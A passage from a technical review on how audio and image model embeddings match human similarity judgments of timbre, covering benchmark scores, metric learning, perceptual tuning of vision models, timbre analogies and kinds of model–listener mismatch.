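Nobody has published a noise ceiling for the whole benchmark. For Siedenburg and colleagues' mixed set, two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.94, which allows a rough estimate for that dataset. If such ratings are normally distributed, a perfect model would order about 92 percent of comparisons the same way as one of the groups. The benchmark excludes comparisons with nearly equal ratings, which should raise this figure.

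Smaller groups of listeners need not lower the ceiling much. Even for the smallest groups, which had six listeners, the ceiling would be about 90 percent if any two listeners' ratings correlated at 0.6, the low end of what Siedenburg and colleagues found within each kind of sound. LAION-CLAP, at about 72 percent, would then be roughly halfway between chance and the ceiling.

Listeners may agree less about the timbre of whole pieces than about the timbre of single notes. In *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026), music experts compared excerpts that strongly resembled one another and agreed less about timbre and harmony than about other attributes. An estimate of listener agreement based on single notes would then be too high for this task.

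### Telling close neighbours apart

Overall triplet agreement includes easy comparisons, such as whether a flute is closer to a clarinet or to a cymbal. *Acoustic Representations for Perceptual Timbre Similarity* (Vahidi, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) uses a harder test, comparing only the five sounds that listeners rated most similar to each reference sound, which gives ten comparisons per reference. The paper tests MFCCs, joint time-frequency scattering (JTFS) and OpenL3, a pretrained network.

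| Dataset | MFCCs | OpenL3 | JTFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barthet, simulated clarinet | 71% | 77% | 88% |
| Grey, wind and string tones | 57% | 64% | 61% |
| Grey and Gordon, exchanged envelopes | 41% | 48% | 45% |
| Iverson and Krumhansl, whole notes | 59% | 66% | 64% |
| Iverson and Krumhansl, attacks only | 59% | 59% | 56% |
| Iverson and Krumhansl, attacks removed | 57% | 54% | 54% |
| Lakatos, pitched instruments | 64% | 73% | 61% |
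| Lakatos, percussion | 53% | 55% | 48% |
| Lakatos, combined | 55% | 53% | 55% |
| McAdams, synthesized instruments and hybrids | 62% | 63% | 58% |
| Patil, A3 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Patil, D4 | 48% | 60% | 54% |
| Patil, G-sharp 4 | 58% | 64% | 45% |
| Siedenburg, recordings | 73% | 71% | 65% |
| Siedenburg, chimeras | 68% | 69% | 61% |
| Siedenburg, mixed set | 58% | 56% | 50% |

The averages over these datasets are 59 percent for MFCCs, 62 for OpenL3 and 58 for JTFS. MFCCs score almost ten points lower here than on the overall benchmark. The restriction to neighbours may not explain the whole drop, because the two tests also use different datasets and Vahidi and colleagues did not exclude small differences between ratings. Still, a musician searching a library for the closest match to a sound needs these fine distinctions, on which the representations often score not far above chance.

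The ratings in the clarinet dataset are easier to match than those in the other datasets. Vahidi and colleagues suggest that they may reflect only acoustic differences, because every sound belongs to the same instrument. This would fit Siedenburg and colleagues' finding that listeners' ratings also reflect what they know about an instrument. But if such knowledge were the main obstacle, all three representations should do better on the unfamiliar chimeras than on ordinary recordings, and they do slightly worse. The clarinet sounds may instead be easier because a single simulated instrument varies in fewer ways.

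Scores for individual datasets are also uncertain. A set of 16 sounds gives only 160 comparisons, many of which share a sound, so the three scores below 50 percent for the exchanged envelopes may be largely due to chance.

### Words such as bright and rough

Audio-text models place words and sounds in the same latent space, which allows another test. If a model represents brightness as people do, the recordings that listeners call bright should lie closest to the word "bright".

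Deng and colleagues compared audio embeddings with timbre ratings for 37 Chinese and 24 Western instruments, which 34 musically trained listeners had rated on 16 words. In their October 2025 results, the similarity LAION-CLAP gave between an instrument's sound and a word correlated positively with the ratings for 12 of the 16 words. The highest correlation they highlight for this model was only 0.35, for "vigorous". MS-CLAP and MuQ-MuLan each had positive correlations for seven words, about as many as expected by chance. MuQ-MuLan's correlation for "vigorous" was −0.48, so instruments that listeners found vigorous tended to lie farther from the word.

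They also applied equalizer settings that earlier listeners had associated with particular words. With one source recording, LAION-CLAP did best and MS-CLAP did worst. In LAION-CLAP, a stronger effect steadily moved the sound closer to the word for 14 of 20 words. A revised version used several source recordings and a somewhat different measure, and the order reversed. The sound tended to move towards the word in 73 percent of cases for MS-CLAP and 62 percent for LAION-CLAP, so a ranking based on one recording evidently does not generalize well. Reverberation gave clearer results, with 83 percent for LAION-CLAP and 88 percent for MuQ-MuLan.

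*Evaluating Timbre-Related Audio Descriptors Across Different Libraries and Multimodal Embeddings* (Czedik-Eysenberg and Reuter, 2025) tested five versions of LAION-CLAP on 40 notes from 20 instruments. Thirty-one listeners rated how bright, rough and percussive each note was. The table gives correlations with their average ratings.

| | Bright | Rough | Percussive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five versions of LAION-CLAP | 0.02 to 0.65 | −0.07 to 0.23 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
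| Best formula reported for the quality | 0.73 (sharpness) | 0.82 (roughness) | 0.71 (percussive minus harmonic loudness) |

The version that did best on "percussive" had almost no correlation for "bright", so a good result for one word is weak evidence of a good result for another. None of the correlations for "rough" was statistically significant. Disagreement among listeners cannot explain this, because although two listeners' roughness ratings correlated at only 0.33 on average, the average over all 31 was very reliable (Cronbach's α = 0.94), and the roughness formula predicted it well.

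Even the result for "bright" may partly reflect pitch. Half of the notes varied in pitch, and across all 40 notes pitch alone correlated with brightness ratings at 0.79, a higher correlation than any version of LAION-CLAP achieved. Among notes of equal pitch, this correlation disappeared. Czedik-Eysenberg and Reuter report the models' correlations only for the full set.

An audio embedding can encode a property even when it matches poorly with words for that property. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) found that a linear formula accurately predicted the loudness of speech recordings from their CLAP embeddings (*R*² = 0.92). The same formula gave no consistent order when applied to verbal descriptions of loudness. Descriptions of reverberation, such as "dry" and "long reverb", did fall in the right places, which fits the clearer results for reverberation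 in Deng and colleagues' experiment. A musician may therefore get better results by searching with an example sound than with a word.

### Whole pieces and natural sounds

For musical excerpts rather than single notes, agreement between embeddings and listeners varies with how different the sounds are. *Interpretable and Perceptually-Aligned Music Similarity with Pretrained Embeddings* (Vohra and Akama, 2026) used five-second excerpts from a listening test in which 281 people chose which of two excerpts was more similar to a third. When all three excerpts came from different pieces, LAION-CLAP matched the majority choice in 71.9 percent of cases and MuQ-MuLan in 72.4 percent. When one of the two options came from the same piece as the reference, agreement rose to 89.3 and 96.6 percent.

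Drums were easier than guitars when each excerpt contained only one instrument. With excerpts from three different pieces, LAION-CLAP scored 78.5 percent on drums and 64.2 percent on guitars. Vohra and Akama kept only cases in which the listeners largely agreed, so all these figures exclude the hardest choices.

Some models come much closer to listeners on everyday sounds. Seidle, Feather and McPherson-McNato (2025), in *Training on Ecologically Relevant Tasks Improves Alignment*, asked 50 people to rate the similarity of two-second clips of speech, music, impacts and other common sounds, then compared the ratings with 17 neural networks. The networks trained on several tasks almost reached the limit set by the listeners' reliability, a split-half correlation of 0.93. Others did worse than a simple model of how sound energy varies over time and frequency.

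Seidle and colleagues' choice of pairs may have favoured one of the best kinds of network. To cover the full range of similarity, they selected pairs spread evenly over the similarity scores of a network trained on several tasks. This gave that network many clearly similar and clearly different pairs, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Everyday sounds also differ more obviously than matched instrument notes, so a network that separates speech from impacts can score well on them without placing an oboe correctly between a clarinet and a trumpet.

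## Training models on human similarity judgments

Researchers can use similarity judgments to train a model as well as to test it. Metric learning changes how a model measures distance, so that items people find similar end up close together. It has produced some almost perfect fits to timbre ratings, but mainly for the sounds used in training. Image researchers have far more judgments to learn from, and their results show more clearly when such training helps.

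### Learning weights from comparisons

The simplest kind of metric learning keeps a model's features and learns one weight for each. If *aₖ* and *bₖ* are the values of feature *k* for sounds *a* and *b*, the squared distance is

*D*(*a*, *b*) = Σₖ *u*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)²

A large weight *u*ₖ makes feature *k* contribute more to the distance, and a weight of 0 removes the feature. A more flexible version multiplies the embeddings by a matrix before measuring distance, which can also combine features. Avitan and Golan used such a matrix to score models, but the aim here is to use the adjusted distances afterwards. Researchers can also fine-tune the network, which changes the features themselves.

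Weights can be learned from ratings or from comparisons. Suppose listeners judge that sound A is closer than sound B to a reference sound R. The triplet loss measures how badly the model's distances violate this judgment:

loss = max(0, *m* + *D*(*R*, *A*) − *D*(*R*, *B*))

The margin *m* is how much farther away B should be than A. Once B is at least that much farther away, the loss is 0 and the comparison no longer affects the weights.

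For example, suppose a model has two features, attack and brightness, both with a weight of 1. Sound A differs from R by 1 unit of attack and 2 of brightness, so its squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5. Sound B differs by 2 units of attack and has the same brightness, so its squared distance is 4. The model wrongly puts B closer to R. With a margin of 1, the loss is 1 + 5 − 4 = 2.

While the loss is above 0, it changes at a rate of 1 − 4 = −3 per unit of attack weight and 4 − 0 = 4 per unit of brightness weight. To lower the loss, training subtracts the step size times this rate from each weight. With a step size of 0.1, the attack weight rises to 1.3 and the brightness weight falls to 0.6. The squared distances are now 3.7 for A and 5.2 for B, so the order is right and the loss is 0. Real training repeats this for thousands of comparisons, which often move the weights in different directions.

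### Fitting published timbre ratings

In *Learning metrics on spectrotemporal modulations reveals the perception of musical instrument timbre* (2020), Thoret, Caramiaux and colleagues applied metric learning to the ratings from earlier timbre experiments. Their features were spectrotemporal modulations, which describe how quickly a sound's spectrum changes over time and how closely its peaks are spaced across frequency. Models of the auditory cortex use similar features.

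Pascal and Lagrange (2024), in *On the Robustness of Musical Timbre Perception Models*, fitted metrics to the same collection of 17 datasets, each with 11 to 20 sounds. For each dataset, they looked for the weights that gave the highest correlation between the distances and the average ratings. They also tried other representations, including MERT, a network trained on music. The table shows, for two of the datasets, how much of the variation in ratings the fitted distances explain.

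| Representation | Features | Siedenburg, recordings | Lakatos, pitched instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory spectrum | 128 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Spectrotemporal modulations | 30,976 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Fourier spectrum | 513 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Time–frequency scattering | 2,204 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| CLAP | 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Encodec | 128 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| MERT, averaged | 768 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| MERT, concatenated | 9,984 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

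Across all 17 datasets, the median was 0.77 for spectrotemporal modulations and 0.97 for the concatenated MERT features.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the metrics would predict new ratings. A set of 20 sounds has only 190 pairs, so the concatenated MERT features provide more than 50 weights for every rating. With that many weights, even random features could fit the ratings. Random features place all sounds about equally far apart, so small changes in the weights could slightly raise or lower each distance to match any pattern of ratings. These small differences would be enough because correlation doesn't depend on their size.

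In the mixed set of recordings and chimeras, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.94, so a model that captured everything the groups had in common would explain only about 94 percent of the variation in one group's ratings. The MERT metrics explained 100 percent, to two decimal places, for both groups, so part of their fit must be to noise from who happened to take part. Metrics based on spectrotemporal modulations explained only 53 and 46 percent.

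Time–frequency scattering has twice as many features as CLAP but fits much worse, so the number of features does not fully explain the fit. Either CLAP's features are more useful for timbre or the search found better weights for them.

Pascal and Lagrange tested how noise affects the metrics. They added random errors to the ratings, learned new weights from the altered ratings, and compared the resulting distances with the original ratings. MERT still did best when the errors were no larger than what Pascal and Lagrange consider typical of human ratings. With larger errors, spectrotemporal modulations lost accuracy more slowly, and CLAP did fairly well throughout. But the experiment used the same sounds for training and testing, so it does not show whether the metrics work for other sounds.

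### Sorting playing techniques

Composers may want to search a large library for a sound that resembles one they already have. Lostanlen, El-Hajj and colleagues trained a metric for this purpose in *Time–Frequency Scattering Accurately Models Auditory Similarities Between Instrumental Playing Techniques*. They used a library of 25,444 orchestral recordings that includes mutes and unusual playing techniques. Two composition professors rated 235 combinations of instrument, mute and technique for how closely any other instrument could imitate them, and the researchers kept 78.

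Thirty-one listeners sorted the sounds on a screen by giving similar ones the same colour. This took each listener 30 to 60 minutes, whereas rating all 3,003 pairs would have taken several hours. Each listener formed between 3 and 19 groups, and the researchers combined these groupings into a consensus with 19 groups.

The researchers used 1,180 time–frequency scattering coefficients as features, which also describe modulations. A violin note with vibrato, for instance, has a peak at 6 Hz, the rate at which the player's left hand moves. This peak is absent without vibrato, and a tremolo has a peak at 12 Hz instead. The researchers learned a matrix that adjusts the distances between sounds, using a triplet loss and a term that pulls neighbouring sounds together.

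The listeners had heard only one recording of each combination of instrument, mute and technique, usually middle C at medium loudness. To get more training data, the researchers assigned all recordings of the same combination to the same group, whatever their pitch and loudness. This gave them 9,346 labelled notes. To score the metric against a given listener's grouping, they found each note's five nearest neighbours and counted how many belonged to the same group as the note in that listener's grouping.

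| Method | Neighbours in the listener's group |
|---|---|
| Scattering with metric learning | 99.0% |
| Scattering with metric learning, tested on the half of the notes left out of training | 96.2% |
| Scattering without metric learning | 92.9% |
| MFCCs with metric learning | 81.8% |

When trained on half of the notes, the metric scored 96.2 percent on the other half and 96.5 percent on the training notes, so it had not simply memorized individual recordings.

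The test is easier than it sounds, however, because each combination has about 120 recordings, all with the same label. A search tool could return the same oboe trill a semitone higher and be right for every listener. The listeners grouped the sounds quite differently, so an average score of 99 percent across all of them suggests that most of the neighbours were recordings of the same combination. The metric can evidently recognize a technique at different pitches, but the score is weak evidence that it could correctly judge whether a muted trumpet is closer to an oboe or to a viola.

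The result still supports Lostanlen and colleagues' recommendation to adjust scattering features before using them to measure similarity. Unadjusted scattering features did no better than MFCCs when Vahidi and colleagues compared close neighbours.

### From one experiment to another

A metric is most useful if it works for sounds and listeners outside its training data. The evidence that timbre metrics do this is weak. Pascal and Lagrange fitted and scored each metric on the same sounds. Lostanlen and colleagues tested on held-out notes, but these came from the same library as the training notes, and their labels came from the same listeners.

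Thoret and colleagues conclude that timbre has both generic and experiment-specific acoustic correlates, so a metric learned from one experiment should carry over only partly to another. This is expected because ratings can only show how much weight to give to differences among the sounds that were rated. CDPAM was trained on judgments of speech quality and matched timbre ratings poorly, which is another reason to be cautious about applying a learned metric to other kinds of sound.

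A better test would be to learn the weights from several experiments and use them to predict the ratings in another experiment that had different sounds and listeners. Researchers would have to leave out any recordings the experiments share. Unless a metric passes such a test, it is safer to treat it as a description of the experiment it came from.

### Tuning image models

Image researchers have enough judgments to fine-tune whole networks. In 2023, Fu and colleagues collected NIGHTS, a set of about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. In each triplet, people chose which of two images was more like a reference. All three images showed roughly the same content but differed in features such as pose, layout, colour and the number of objects. Each triplet in the set was judged by 6 to 10 people, who all made the same choice.

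Fu and colleagues used NIGHTS to train DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that combines three image networks. DreamSim was better than the original networks at finding similar images. They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. DreamSim matched people's choices better with this method than when they retrained all the weights.

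Also in 2023, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and others used odd-one-out choices from THINGS, a collection of photographs of many kinds of objects, to learn a linear map of the networks' existing features. The map improved both the match with human judgments and performance on other tasks, but only when training included a strong regularization term, which limits how far the map can distort the original embeddings.

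Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, asked whether tuning on NIGHTS also helps with tasks other than judging similarity. They tuned five networks and a combination of three networks on 13,900 triplets, using a triplet loss with a margin of 0.05, and compared each with its original version. The counts below include several measures for each dataset, so they are not independent results.

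| Task | Comparisons in which tuning helped | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 | DINOv2's average error on one dataset fell from 1.18 to 0.84 objects |
| Finding the same garment in a shop photograph | 18 of 18 | CLIP's first choice was right 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6% |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 | DINO improved on 17 of 18 measures, DINOv2 on 10 of 18 |
| Marking out objects (segmentation) | 16 of 20 | DINO improved on all ten measures, DINOv2 on six |
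| Classifying natural images | 7 of 42 | DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds fell from 95.9% to 89.7% |

The gains and losses fit the kind of similarity people judged. People comparing images in NIGHTS had to pay attention to layout and number. For every network, tuning made a classifier that located a shape in an image 13 to 22 percentage points more accurate. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that tuning harms tasks such as telling pet breeds apart partly because two breeds in the same pose may look very similar overall.

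Tuning improved counting when the researchers used the counts of the images with the nearest embeddings. When they instead trained a classifier on the embeddings for one of the same datasets, accuracy fell for five of the six models. Sundaram and colleagues point out that accuracy treats a count of 7 and a count of 3 as equally wrong when the answer is 8. Another possible reason is that tuning made the number of objects matter more in the distances without adding information about it, which would help a nearest-neighbour search but not a classifier that could already pick out that information.

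A further experiment shows that the kind of judgment matters. Sundaram and colleagues trained models on the same number of triplets from three other sources. Triplets from THINGS made counting and garment search worse. Triplets of small image distortions, and triplets made from ordinary category labels, made little difference. The gains from NIGHTS therefore did not come simply from extra training. With NIGHTS, garment search improved at first and then declined after about 1,000 training steps, although it stayed better than before tuning.

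This contrasts with the gains that Muttenthaler, Linhardt and others got from THINGS. They used a regularized linear map and tested different tasks, so the two results do not contradict each other. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) later aligned image models with human judgments at several levels of abstraction, which improved both generalization and predictions of uncertainty. Adding context improved even the tuned encoders that Born and colleagues tested, so a single adjustment still misses some of how people judge similarity.

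### Asking a model for ratings

Some models match human similarity judgments fairly well without being tuned on them. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used photographs of 360 rocks and asked vision-language models, which take both images and text, to rate the similarity of every pair from 1 to 9. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map.

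After the map from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, was fitted to a map based on human ratings, the positions of the rocks correlated at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size. The correlation for red–green hue was only 0.32. It rose to 0.80 with a ten-dimensional map, so GPT-4o's ratings did reflect hue, but less strongly.

Sanders and colleagues also used the maps to predict how people in another experiment had classified 120 of the rocks into ten geological types. They assumed that people compare a new rock with examples they remember, and that similarity falls off exponentially with distance. The map from human ratings explained 83.5 percent of the variation in people's answers, and the map from GPT-4o's ratings explained 89.5 percent. Maps based on embedding distances explained less, 72.9 percent for a version of CLIP and 55.0 percent for the image classifier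 ResNet-50.

GPT-4o's ratings may predict classification better than human ratings because they are less noisy, as Sanders and colleagues suggest. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings. GPT-4o may also have recognized some of the rocks and rated those of the same type as more similar, which would make it easier to predict how people sort them into types. The advantage nearly disappeared (92.8 compared with 92.1 percent) when the researchers added five more dimensions rated by people and let all the dimensions' weights vary.

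GPT-4o's ratings are answers to a question, so they do not show that distances in its latent space match human perception. But ratings like these could provide more training data. If an audio model could do the same for timbre, researchers could check a sample of its ratings against listeners' ratings, then use the model's ratings to tune another model's embeddings.

### Whether tuned features are easier to understand

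Researchers have also hoped that tuning a model to human judgments would make it easier for people to understand. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, tested this with DINOv2, a version of DINOv2 tuned on NIGHTS, and the newer DINOv3. They used a sparse autoencoder to split each model's activations into 7,680 features, of which only a few are active at a time.

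The 119 participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new picture. A score of 50 is chance level.

| Model | Agreement with NIGHTS | Median interpretability score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 71.2 | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.1 | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 tuned on NIGHTS | 95.5% | 86.8 | 77.0% |

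The tuned model's features were significantly easier to locate than those of the other two, but it was 7 percentage points less accurate at classifying images.

In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, however, the same researchers compared six untuned models and found no significant relation between interpretability and agreement with NIGHTS (*r* = −0.41). Agreement with THINGS, which concerns broader differences between kinds of object, did correlate with interpretability (*r* = 0.84, *p* = 0.04).

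One reason may be that the six models hardly differed in their agreement with NIGHTS, which ranged from 83.5 to 87.8 percent. Tuning raised DINOv2 well above this range. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same models, suggests another explanation. It also asked people to describe the features in words, and analysed responses from 377 participants. The best predictor of interpretability was how small an area of the picture each feature covered (ρ = 0.91 for locating features and 0.99 for how well the descriptions fitted). Tuning on NIGHTS also made DINOv2's features more local, which may be why they became easier to understand.

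The correlation with THINGS is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only six models. On another set of broad similarity judgments, the correlation with people's ability to locate features was 0.71 but was not statistically significant.

A model's features can also be about as interpretable without training on similarity judgments. One of the six, a vision transformer trained on category labels, had an interpretability score of 86 and an accuracy of 78.9 percent, both close to those of the tuned DINOv2. Researchers could test whether human judgments made the difference by tuning DINOv2 on triplets made from category labels and repeating the clicking test.

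### What this means for a timbre model

Tian and colleagues' collection has 2,614 rated pairs, so only a small adjustment is realistic. Learning one weight for each of 40 MFCCs would leave about 65 ratings per weight, although pairs that share a sound are not independent. An embedding of 1,024 numbers would leave fewer than three ratings per weight, so training would need strong regularization. In either case, researchers should test the result on an experiment left out of training.

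If the weights carried over, they could directly improve a search tool, which chooses its results by distance. The image results suggest that the judgments should concern the differences users care about. Training on ratings of matched notes would be reasonable for a tool that finds similar instrument tones, but it could make the model worse at recognizing playing techniques or recording conditions.

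The same weights would help much less if a musician were moving a slider between a flute and a trumpet. Changing the weights, or applying any linear map to measure distance, leaves the midpoint of a straight line equally far from both ends. If the decoder is unchanged, that point also produces the same sound. Changing the sounds in between requires choosing another path or retraining the generative model, as researchers do with perceptually regularized VAEs.

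## What mismatches show about concept generalization

When a model's distances disagree with listeners' judgments, the disagreement matters most if the model uses those distances to decide which new sounds belong to a concept. Shepard's 1987 law describes how people make such decisions. It states that the chance of extending a response from one item to another falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Psychological distance is the distance on a map made from people's own judgments. In its simplest form, the law is

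*g*(*d*) = exp(−*d*)

Shepard explained the curve by assuming that the first item belongs to a region of items that should get the same response, and that people don't know how large the region is. A nearby item is probably inside the region too, while a distant item is inside only if the region is large.

Suppose someone learns to call a trumpet note "brassy", and the perceived distance from that note is 1 for a trombone note and 2 for a clarinet note. If the chance of extending the word to another note is exp(−distance), it is 0.37 for the trombone and 0.14 for the clarinet. A model that swaps the two distances is more likely to extend the word to the clarinet than to the trombone. A model that doubles both distances keeps the right order, but the chances fall to 0.14 and 0.02, so its concept is much narrower than the person's.

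### Analogies between timbres

People also generalize relations. A composer might want to change a cello note the way a mute changes a trumpet note. Ratings of single pairs do not show whether listeners hear two such changes as the same, so researchers have asked listeners to complete analogies of the form "timbre A is to timbre B as timbre C is to which sound?"

The parallelogram rule predicts the answer from a timbre space. It takes the step from A to B and repeats it from C, which gives the ideal point

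*I* = *C* + *B* − *A*

If A is at (1, 2), B at (3, 3) and C at (2, 5), the ideal point is (4, 6). Listeners should choose the available sound closest to it.

*A Parallelogram Model of Timbre Analogies* (Ehresman, 1977) tested the rule with 15 of Grey's simplified instrument tones. Five musically experienced and five untrained listeners first rated how dissimilar the tones were. Ehresman turned their ratings into a two-dimensional map, with one dimension for brightness and one for how closely together the upper harmonics start. He then made 20 analogies from randomly chosen tones. Each had four possible answers, one in each of four distance ranges from the ideal point: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1 unit. Another 20 swapped B and C, which leaves the parallelogram unchanged.

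Nine of the ten listeners ranked the four answers to each analogy. The table shows how often they ranked each answer best. If they had chosen at random, every figure would be 25 percent. The last column is explained below.

| Answer | Ranked best | Expected from an exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the ideal point | 42.2% | 38% |
| Second closest | 32.2% | 28% |
| Third closest | 16.9% | 20% |
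| Farthest | 8.6% | 14% |

Listeners chose the predicted sound well above chance but less than half the time. Musical training made little difference (40.6 percent for experienced listeners and 43.5 percent for the others).

Ehresman also tested whether simpler rules could explain listeners' rankings. The share of listeners who ranked an answer best correlated at −0.52 with the answer's distance from the ideal point, and at −0.39 with its distance from B, which ignores the direction of the step. Using brightness alone, the correlations were −0.39 for the parallelogram and −0.31 for distance from B. Listeners therefore seem to have used both the direction of the change and more than one dimension, although the full parallelogram predicted their rankings only moderately better than the simpler rules.

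The map limited how well the rule could do. Its distances correlated with the listeners' ratings at only 0.62, and usually no tone lay at the ideal point. Ehresman suggested synthesizing sounds to lie exactly there, which would be a fairer test of the rule.

Ehresman also fitted an exponential curve, citing a 1957 article by Shepard, and estimated that preference falls as exp(−1.33*d*). The last column of the table applies this curve to four answers spaced 0.25 apart. Actual preferences fell faster, probably because Ehresman left out answers that no one had ranked best when he estimated the rate. The curve's predictions correlated with the choices at 0.52, no better than distance alone, so the experiment shows that preference falls with distance but does not show that the decline is exponential.

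Ehresman and his adviser, David Wessel, presented the idea of timbre analogies to a wider audience in 1978. According to McAdams, listeners judged how similar the intervals between pairs of timbres were, by analogy with intervals between pitches. According to *Real-time Timbre Remapping with Differentiable DSP* (2024), the parallelogram rule could predict listeners' answers in this work too.

In *Perception of Timbral Analogies*, McAdams and Cunible (1992) asked electroacoustic composers and nonmusicians to complete analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" using complex synthetic tones from an existing timbre space. Listeners chose between two answers, D and D′. The step from C to D had about the same length and direction as the step from A to B. Both groups found the task difficult. Overall, their choices supported the rule that the two steps should match, much more strongly for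 the composers, but the abstract does not report how often they chose D.

McAdams and Cunible used five versions of each type of comparison, taken from different parts of the timbre space, and the rule failed for some of them. McAdams attributes this to specificities, peculiarities that set one sound apart from the others, which the researchers had ignored when choosing the sounds. A specificity acts like an extra dimension on which only one sound varies. If B has a specificity of 11, the step from A to B includes a change of √11, or about 3.3, along that dimension, and no step between two other sounds can reproduce it. McAdams concludes that timbral intervals may work only with synthesized or blended sounds. Recognizing the instruments may also interfere, because listeners then hear a change of player instead of a movement between timbres.

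### Analogies in learned embeddings

Language researchers made the same rule famous with word2vec, a model that learns an embedding for each word from the words around it. *From Context to Concept* (2018) applied word2vec to music, treating chords somewhat like words. It compared the step from a key's main chord to the chord a fifth above it, such as C major to G major, with the same step in other keys. The angle between the steps would be 0 degrees if they formed perfect parallelograms, but the angles were between 108.8 and 121.3 degrees. The paper interprets this narrow range as a sign that the model had learned how keys are related.

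The range is weak evidence for analogies. The angle between the steps from C to G and from F to C was 121.3 degrees. If the three chords were equally far apart, these steps would be two sides of an equilateral triangle, and the angle would be 120 degrees.

No one appears to have given a learned audio model the analogy test that listeners took. *Real-time Timbre Remapping with Differentiable DSP* uses timbre analogies to control synthesizers, but relies on the earlier listening studies for its perceptual basis. A simple way to run the test would be to embed Ehresman's 15 tones, compute *C* + *B* − *A* for each of his 40 analogies, and check whether the model ranks the four answers as listeners did. Researchers should also score the answers by their distance from *B* alone, since a model could do fairly well just by ranking sounds similar to *B* highest.

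A good result would not require the right distances. If a matrix *M* stretches, rotates or mixes the dimensions, then

*M*(*C* + *B* − *A*) = *MC* + *MB* − *MA*

so the ideal point moves along with the sounds. McAdams makes a similar point about listeners, whose different weights for brightness and attack should not disturb timbral intervals. A model with the wrong weights could therefore put the ideal point in the right place, although a different answer might then be closest to it.

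### Kinds of mismatch

A low agreement score can have several causes, which have different consequences for generalization. The table lists five, a test for each, and whether a linear transformation of the embeddings could fix it.

| Mismatch | Linear repair | Revealing test |
|---|---|---|
| A dimension is missing | Impossible | Sounds that differ only in that property |
| The dimensions have the wrong weights | Possible | Whether weights learned from one experiment improve predictions for another |
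| A dimension has a stretched scale | Usually impossible | Judgments of midpoints, equal steps or analogies |
| An unwanted factor, such as pitch, affects the distances | Possible if the factor has its own directions | The same instruments at several pitches |
| Sounds are acoustically close but people hear different sources | Possible if the embedding encodes the source | Pairs equally far apart acoustically, from the same and from different kinds of instrument |

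A missing dimension is the most serious mismatch. If an embedding records only a note's average spectrum, a note with a sharp attack and one with a slow attack can have the same embedding. No later step can then separate them, and a model that learns "plucked" from one would apply it to the other.

When a model has the wrong weights, the information is present but counts too much or too little. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2025) notes that regression can ignore the irrelevant parts of an embedding, whereas RSA cannot. If a model scores poorly on RSA but well after fitting, and the fitted version also works for new sounds, the model probably has the wrong weights or an unwanted factor.

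A stretched scale can reverse the order of distances. Perceived attack roughly follows the logarithm of attack time, so an attack of 40 milliseconds sounds much closer to one of 80 (a factor of 2) than to one of 4 (a factor of 10). A model that encodes attack in milliseconds gives differences of 40 and 36, which puts the 40-millisecond attack slightly closer to the 4-millisecond one. Changing the weight on attack multiplies both differences equally, so it can't correct the order.

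Analogies can reveal that a model stretches a perceptual scale even when it puts sounds in the right order. Suppose listeners give sounds A, B and C brightness values of 1, 2 and 3. The ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" then has a value of 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. A model that squares these values has 1, 4 and 9, so its ideal point is 9 + 4 − 1 = 12, which corresponds to a brightness of only about 3.5 for listeners.

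Mismatches involving pitch are harder to judge, because people do not ignore pitch completely either. In experiments that McAdams reviews, Marozeau and colleagues (2003) found similar timbre spaces at three different pitches, and listeners could disregard pitch differences of less than an octave. When Marozeau and de Cheveigné (2007) varied pitch over 18 semitones, it appeared as a separate dimension and shifted the one related to brightness. Untrained listeners in a study by Handel and Erickson (2001) could tell that two notes came from the same instrument only if they were within about an octave of each other. Steele and Williams (2006) found that musicians could still do this about 80 percent of the time across two and a half octaves.

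If a model places two flute notes far apart in its latent space, the mismatch with listeners is clearer when the notes differ by a tone than when they differ by two octaves. Most timbre benchmarks cannot detect either mismatch, because all the notes in a dataset have the same pitch. This limitation matters for generative models because some variational autoencoders organize their latent spaces primarily by pitch.

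The last mismatch arises because listeners' ratings reflect the kind of instrument as well as its acoustics, as Siedenburg and colleagues found. Giordano and McAdams (2010) reanalysed many earlier experiments and found that listeners often confused instruments with a similar physical structure, such as clarinets and saxophones, but seldom confused a trumpet with a bassoon. A purely acoustic model has no information about the kind of instrument. This is a problem when searching for trumpet-like instruments, but a composer looking for an unexpected substitute may prefer the acoustic match.

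### Model metamers

All these tests use sounds that a researcher thought to include. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead searched for sounds and images that a model treats as equivalent to natural ones. They call these model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as some mixtures of light.

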